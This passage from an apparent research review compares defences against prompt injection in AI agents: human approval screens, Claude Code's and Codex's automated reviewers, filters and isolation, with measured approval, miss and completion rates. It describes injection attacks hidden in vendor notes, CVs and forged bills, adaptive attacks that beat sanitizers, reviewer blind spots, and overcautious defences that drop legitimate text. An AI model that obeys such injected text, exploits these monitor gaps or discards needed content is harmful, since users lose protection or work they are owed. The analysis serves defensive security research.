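People could have been less careful in the experiment than they would be at work, because nothing of their own was at stake and some may have decided, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. They could also have been more careful, because they knew someone was watching and the command was openly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make it look routine. The experiment covers only one company's product, and Anthropic published it to support replacing these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The post gives no refusal rate for the ordinary prompts in the study, so it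 is unclear how many of the 143 had read the command and how many refused prompts often.

### Four versions of the approval screen

The testers saw a conventional prompt, and a better one might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, from November 2026, tested four versions of the prompt on requests that are hard to judge from the prompt alone. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent fill `report.csv` with the raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to email the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

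The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each volunteer answered 12 requests, six of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The screens differed as follows:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
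- The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked them. For the example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It highlighted the steps that supported this statement and left the verdict to the reviewer.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
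|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Linked account | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the facts reduced unsafe approvals from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120, but the size and direction of this effect are uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the linked account than with the log.

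Better screens also took more effort to use. Participants took twice as long to decide with the linked account as with the bare prompt, and they rated the workload at 43, compared with 27. They also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 instead of 10. A 33-second prompt could be acceptable for an agent that rarely asks, but it would probably take too much time with a coding agent that asks dozens of times a day.

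The linked account did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. With both the log and the linked account, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests. The researchers also assumed that the account was correct. In a separate test, the software that tracks where files come from flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Reviewers who rely on the account could be worse off when the account misses something, and the researchers recommend testing this with deliberately wrong accounts.

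### Why the refusal rates differ so much

With a bare prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. For the testers, the dangerous command was one prompt in a long session.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, separates a reviewer's ability to tell good requests from bad ones from her willingness to refuse. It assumes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that she refuses when the impression exceeds her threshold. Impressions from good and bad requests follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the curves measures her ability:

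```
d′ = z(share of bad requests refused) − z(share of good requests refused)
```

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For the bare prompt, d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.083) = −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26.

Suppose the same people used an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful, and raised their threshold for refusing until they refused only 1% of good requests. With the same d′, they would refuse about 14% of bad ones, almost exactly the rate among Anthropic's testers. The match is partly luck, since the 1% is an assumption and the two studies used different people and requests. But it shows that the volunteers may have been no better than the testers at recognising danger.

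By the same calculation, reviewers with the linked account would refuse about 29% of bad requests instead of 76%. The model is crude and treats all participants as one reviewer. Still, the 24.2% approval rate probably understates how often reviewers would approve bad requests in everyday use, where most requests are legitimate.

### Other experiments on supervising agents

In both experiments, participants had to approve or refuse a specific request. Li, Dai and colleagues studied whether people notice on their own that an agent is working against them in *Are You Sure?* (2026). They gave 303 people recruited online three tasks each to do with an agent that the researchers had compromised. For example, when participants had to choose the best job candidate from a set of CVs, hidden text in one CV made the agent favour that candidate. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about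 whether anything had seemed unusual.

Of the participants who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% reported something unusual or were unsure. The share was 20.0% with a small warning beside every reply and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted participants when the agent's output was suspicious, so most people still reported nothing unusual. The interrupting alert is the most relevant condition for isolated agents, whose prompts also interrupt the user at the critical moment.

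The alerts worked better when the output was easy to check. They raised detection from 6.3% to 40% in a task about cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% in one where the agent inflated a travel price. People who missed an attack despite the alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

These percentages are rough. Li, Dai and colleagues write that they randomly assigned about 100 people to each type of warning, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals did worse than other users. With the general notice, though, the two groups' rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, a difference of a few people. The data still suggest that technical expertise offers little protection.

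A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could look things up themselves. They judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and 77.1% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

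The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display. The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The agent's errors were accidental, and a study of 12 people can't settle much, but the result is a reason not to judge a prompt by its users' confidence.

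People can miss problems even when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, the user with the forged bill can read the whole prompt carefully and still not think to check the account number against an older bill.

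*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Whether people read rarer prompts more carefully

If fatigue causes most missed attacks, the smaller number of prompts from an isolated agent should by itself make its users more reliable.

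The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is the most direct evidence for this, though it has the weaknesses already described. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. In the simulation, as an agent refers more actions to its reviewer, protection first rises because she sees more of the dangerous ones, then falls because she tires. But the simulation used only 125 coding actions, with language models in place of human judges, and the paper says the next step is to measure how quickly real reviewers tire. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, but they still list the idea that people review less closely when requests accumulate as a hypothesis to test.

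Yan's experiment comes closer to a test, because its groups supervised the same simulated day with different numbers of prompts. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants judged every action, and others wrote their own rules. In another group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones.

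| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model removes routine prompts | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Participants' own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Removing routine prompts did not make people stricter, even though it raised the share of prompts that involved unrequested actions from 39% to 70%. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds when they saw all 18 prompts. They may have read more carefully, or the remaining prompts may have been harder.

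The high approval rate among participants with their own rules, 66.8%, is harder to interpret because people who had ruled out a kind of action never saw a prompt about it. The rate comes only from those who had left the question open. Even so, participants in this group approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Fewer prompts could still help in real use. The groups had 34 to 44 people, so Yan could have missed a modest improvement. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to develop. The unrequested actions were also not attacks, and some were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most participants approved.

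Fewer prompts reduce fatigue, but harmful requests could still be rare among the prompts that remain. The signal detection example shows how much that rarity could lower the refusal rate. The early-session result suggests that fewer prompts would help somewhat, but nobody has shown that users would then catch harmful requests reliably.

No published trial appears to have shown an isolated agent's prompts to real users during an attack. No person answered the prompts in the tests of Kolluri and colleagues or FlowSH. *ArguShield* (2026), a system that limits which personal data an agent may disclose, also simulated its users' answers and says that simulation doesn't replace a study with real people.

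ConLeash comes closest, because its software tracks sensitive data and 16 people used its prompts. But its planner is not isolated, and Li and colleagues mainly measured which permissions people chose and how they rated the interface. Participants felt better informed and more confident about what they had allowed. Given the results of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, that confidence is weak evidence of whether they would refuse an attack.

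A proper trial would use an isolated agent's actual approval prompts over several days, with rare planted attacks. It would randomly vary the number of prompts and record which good and bad requests users refuse. It could also test whether users benefit from labels, such as a note that an account number came from an untrusted file.

### What approval does to a guarantee

A flow policy guarantees that certain calls never run. If the agent asks the user about a blocked call instead of refusing it, the guarantee becomes a probability. Let a be the probability that the user approves a blocked attack when asked. Protection on that path is then 1 − a. If the attacker gets k such requests in front of the user, and her answers are independent, the probability that she refuses them all is

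```
(1 − a)ᵏ
```

An attacker can get several chances at approval by planting instructions in several documents. The agent may also try another route after a refusal, which produces a new approval prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan, which would limit these retries.

The next table applies the formula to the measured approval rates. Yan's figures concern unrequested actions, not attacks, so they are only a rough guide.

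| Reviewers | Approval rate (a) | Protection after 1 offer | After 3 offers | After 10 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Yan, participants' own rules | 66.8% | 33.2% | 3.6% | under 0.1% |
| Four-screen study, bare prompt | 55.0% | 45.0% | 9.1% | under 0.1% |
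| Yan, approves every action | 40.3% | 59.7% | 21.2% | 0.6% |
| Four-screen study, full log | 32.5% | 67.5% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| Four-screen study, linked account | 24.2% | 75.8% | 43.6% | 6.3% |
| No prompt, the policy refuses | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with the best screen, an attacker who gets three attempts succeeds more often than not. To keep protection at 99% over ten attempts, a user could approve at most about one attack in 1,000, and all the measured rates are far higher.

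The answers won't be independent. Some people are more careful than others, which makes average protection fall more slowly than the table suggests. In the extreme case, 13.6% of users refuse every attack and the rest approve every one, so average protection stays at 13.6% however many times the attacker tries. But that does little to protect a company if the attacker needs only one employee to approve. Repetition could also change a person's answers, by making her suspicious or wearing her down.

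The formula applies only to attacks that reach an approval prompt. Isolation stops many others earlier by keeping the injected text from the planner. If one attack in ten reached a prompt (an invented figure), 8.6% of all attacks would succeed at the testers' overall approval rate, and 2.4% would with the linked account. A benchmark that runs the same fixed attacks against every agent might therefore still show good protection. But an attacker who knows the design would concentrate on the requests that do reach the user, such as a payment to a forged account number.

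The count of offers also understates the damage from a mistaken endorsement, which can release several harmful actions at once.

Wang and colleagues say that runtime approval offers strong security guarantees but demands a lot of the user's attention, because every sensitive action needs her explicit consent. The measured refusal rates don't support the claim of strong security. Their argument for involving people is stronger where the user's intention is unclear. Only the user knows whether she now wants Bo to have the summary, and no policy or model has the information to work that out. With a forged bill, her intention is clear, and asking her about it doesn't reveal that the account number is wrong.

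### Refusing without asking

If the policy refuses a call outright, protection on that path doesn't depend on how carefully the user reads. SPA does this when it rejects a plan, and ConLeash does it for prohibitions the user stated in advance. ConLeash blocked 341 of the 356 steps in its benchmark that broke such a prohibition, and Li and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that its policy language can't express.

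*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also tested its tracking software as an automatic gate, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, with two small open models as agents. The gate refused any call that the software judged to be a violation or could not assess. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 of 120 attacked runs for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. The gate prevented nearly nine in ten harmful actions, while reviewers using the best screen refused roughly three in four. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different requests.

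Refusing requests outright stops some legitimate tasks. The gate lowered completion of harmless tasks by only 4 of 120 runs for each agent. But when the software could see just part of what one agent was doing, it had to refuse much more, and completion fell to 76.7%. In *ArguShield*'s simulation, refusing every doubtful disclosure lowered success on standard tasks from 97.1% to 92.9%. FlowSH lost about 29 points on its office tasks when nobody could approve a blocked call. The loss depends on how often legitimate work violates the policy, so a designer could have the system refuse outright where that rarely happens and ask the user for approval elsewhere.

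Anthropic has added something similar to Claude Code. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending the user's code or secrets to an outside service. An organisation can add further rules that hold even if one of its own users asks for the action. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An attacker can still trick her into taking one of these deliberate steps, but that is harder than getting her to click once on a prompt she was expecting. However, the classifier is a model and can fail to detect a forbidden action, whereas a flow policy applies the same check every time.

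## What protection without isolation costs

Developers can also protect an agent whose planner reads everything. They can train the model to resist injected instructions, clean the text before the model reads it, or have a second model review each action. The planner sees the data it acts on, so it can attempt the data-dependent tasks that isolated planners fail. But each method relies on a model to recognise an attack, and isolation was designed to avoid that reliance.

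### Claude Code's automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic exempts read-only tools from this review. It also exempts edits to files inside the project, because the developer can undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. A model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly and a hijacked agent can't give it reasons to allow an action. A separate detector scans tool results and warns the agent when the text looks like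 an injection.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

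A wrongly blocked call usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier had blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to its paid testers, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

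The safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one missed about 8%.

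Anthropic says the extra tokens are few but gives no figure, and in August it stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a comparable reviewer built on another model took a median of 3.3 seconds per command and cost 1.7 cents per task. In exchange, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

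OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer, which judges only actions that would leave a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's request and 99.3% of injection attacks of the main kinds.

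### Harm that the reviewer cannot see

Independent tests show larger gaps. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel a stale job when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Of the unsafe actions, 51 were file edits that the classifier never reviewed. For instance, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review.

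Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic reported in August.

A reviewer that reads only the command also can't always tell whether it is safe, because the same command can do different things. `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands. In each pair, the tool that the command ran was harmful in one task and harmless in the other. They ran auto mode with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's own classifier. With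 auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with a harmful tool, compared with 71.6% without any reviewer. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the tasks with a harmless one.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace without network access and shows the reviewer what changed. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report of effects, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of them, so stricter review was a poor substitute for seeing the effects. FlowSH also runs commands before judging them, but it uses a fixed rule instead of a model. Neither of Caper's benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to it, for example with a tool that does no harm until it runs outside the sandbox.

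On SABER, a benchmark of 682 development tasks with hidden dangers, auto mode reduced the share of tasks with harm from 19.7% to 14.8%, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%. Some of that drop probably comes from the surrounding software, since the agent without a reviewer did not run inside Claude Code. Caper safely completed 48.6% of the tasks outside Claude Code and 45.5% inside it.

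### The commissioned injection tests

Anthropic commissioned, and presumably paid, the company Trajectory Labs to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. The table gives attack success rates.

| Agent | With automated reviewer | With permission checks off |
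|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each model faced all 720. The Claude results are therefore mainly evidence of trained resistance, and we can learn little from them about the reviewer. The Codex results are more informative about reviewers, because the Codex reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

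Zero successes in 720 attempts would normally put the true rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But repeats of the same scenario will often end the same way. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, that limit rises to about 4%.

The attacks' designers had also optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the systems under test. Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Within weeks, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. These samples are tiny, but they show that an attacker who studies one product can find weaknesses that a fixed set of scenarios missed.

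### Filters on tool inputs and outputs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a simpler defence that uses two language models as filters. The Minimizer strips tool calls of information the user's task doesn't need, such as a home address in a restaurant query. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like an injected instruction, and the planner reads only the cleaned version. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested the filters on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The CaMeL figures are published results that the researchers could not fully reproduce. All rates are percentages.

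| Defence | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Minimizer | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Both filters | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 53.6 | 54.5 | 0.0 |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack and lowered task completion by nine points, compared with 29 for CaMeL. Adding the Minimizer increased the loss to 25 points because it also removed details that tools needed. On τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 56% to zero without reducing completion. For the same attacked runs in the banking and Slack settings, the Sanitizer took 3,348 seconds, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL.

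The Sanitizer did worse once attackers adapted. It was tested in AgentDojo's Slack setting with three stages of attack, each used only when the previous one had failed. The standard attack never worked. Injections disguised as harmless background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A model that knew about the defence and revised its attack up to ten times raised the total to 30%. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a model to find and delete injections, failed in 75.5% of cases. The test did not include CaMeL, so it doesn't show how much better isolation would have done.

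### Defences that drop legitimate text

A defence can also stop attacks by discarding text that the user needs. Suppose the user asks for a list of all universities mentioned in a document, and the document contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as data adds Stanford to its list, and an overcautious one leaves Stanford out. The last two models are equally secure when measured by an ordinary attack success rate, although the overcautious model's list is incomplete.

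Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built the benchmark SecFid from 1,168 such cases in translation, editing, extraction and counting. They define two measures:

```
security  =  1 − share of cases in which the model executes the inserted text
fidelity  =  1 − share of cases in which the model ignores it
```

None of the 48 configurations tested scored high on both fidelity and security. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity and 47.8% security. SecAlign, a training method that teaches a model to prefer the user's instruction, raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

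Fidelity overstates how well a hijacked model performs, because a response that obeys the attacker doesn't count as ignoring the text. The underlying rates for a smaller model, in percent, are more informative. They can add up to more than 100 because a model may both translate a question and answer it.

| Model | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
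| With SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |

SecAlign made the model drop more text but also handle more text correctly, because the model now answered correctly in many cases where it had previously been hijacked. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt, achieved nearly the same security mostly by making the model drop text. This difference would not be visible from the attack success rate alone.

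The loss may be avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for processing the text and least for executing it. On editing tasks, which the training had not included, the share of text the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share it executed stayed below 1%.

Newer models have the same weakness when they use tools. Three of them resisted every attack in 252 agent scenarios, but fidelity was only 53.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67.1% for GPT-5.4. The commissioned tests of later Claude models report attack success but not fidelity, so some of those models' resistance could also come from dropping content.

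How much text to drop depends on what each mistake costs. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of a hijack and C_fid the cost of losing legitimate text. Dropping the passage is better when

```
α  >  C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)
```

If a hijack does 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, as it might for an agent that makes payments, the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translation service where losing a legitimate sentence does 99 times as much harm as a hijack, the threshold is 99%.

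A quarantined model can drop text too, so isolation doesn't remove this problem. But a quarantined model can't call tools, so hijacking it does less harm. By the same formula, a designer can let it keep more of the suspicious text than an ordinary planner should.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

*AgentDyn*, the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, also tested filters and models trained to resist attacks. The percentages in the next table are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT sets limits from an initial plan and lets a model relax them during the task.

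| Defence | Type | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained resistance | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| DRIFT | Limits based on a plan | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | Isolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

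Filters do not always let agents complete more tasks than isolation does. ProtectAI and PIGuard often misclassified the legitimate third-party instructions in these tasks as attacks. PromptGuard2 let these instructions through but missed many attacks. When it did detect one, it discarded the whole tool result, including what the task needed.

Meta SecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion in *AgentDyn*. Its security gain is modest because attacks on undefended Llama 3.3 70B already succeeded only 11.9% of the time. The undefended model completed only 10% of the tasks, while Meta SecAlign completed 55%, and it is unclear why training against injections would cause that increase. *AgentDyn* also used one fixed attack text, which it acknowledges is weak against the newest models.

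A more recent comparison, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), found that no attack from a set of existing test cases succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The share of tasks completed was 90% with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so perhaps three attacks succeeded against PromptArmor and one against CaMeL. That difference could be due to chance, although the difference in task completion is far too large to be.

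No published study appears to have run Claude Code's reviewer and an isolated agent on the same tasks.

### Statistical and fixed protection

Trained resistance, filters and reviewers lower the probability that an attack succeeds, but the risk adds up over repeated attempts, as it does with approval prompts. The Claude models without a reviewer had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, which gives a 59% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts would succeed. At the classifier's 7% miss rate, there is a 52% chance that at least one of ten dangerous calls gets through. Combining trained resistance with a reviewer lowers the risk further, since an attack must first hijack the agent and then pass the reviewer. But real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a text that works can send it to thousands of people.

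*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests with fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overstate a defence's strength. Defences that relied on a model's judgement eventually leaked secrets, even when combined, whereas a fixed filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Fixed protection therefore doesn't always require isolation. Such a filter presumably works best when the designer can specify exactly what must not get out, which is harder for a payment or an email.

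*CapLite* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how much one fixed check reduces task completion. Its agent, built for small models, uses software to keep values from tool results out of sensitive arguments. Removing that check raised task completion by 5.6 points and let 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeed. Whether the check is worth using depends on what those attacks could do. It probably isn't for an agent that drafts notes, but a bank could reasonably accept the loss in task completion.

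Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers like theirs to provide deterministic guarantees, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment. A flow policy is deterministic, so repeating the same attempt doesn't change the result.

That guarantee covers only what the labels describe. If a tool labels a stranger's text as trusted, the policy always lets it through. If users can approve blocked calls, protection against those calls depends on the users. A flow policy also permits harm that involves no untrusted data. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches may delete a colleague's work even when every label is correct. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for mistakes of this kind.

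A designer could combine the two by having a reviewer answer an isolated agent's approval prompts in place of the user. Codex already works somewhat like this, with a fixed sandbox and a model that decides on exceptions. This design would spare users the prompts, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the forged bill. A classifier like Claude Code's, which never sees tool results, would have only the user's request and the proposed payment to judge by, so it could not tell a genuine account number from a forged one.
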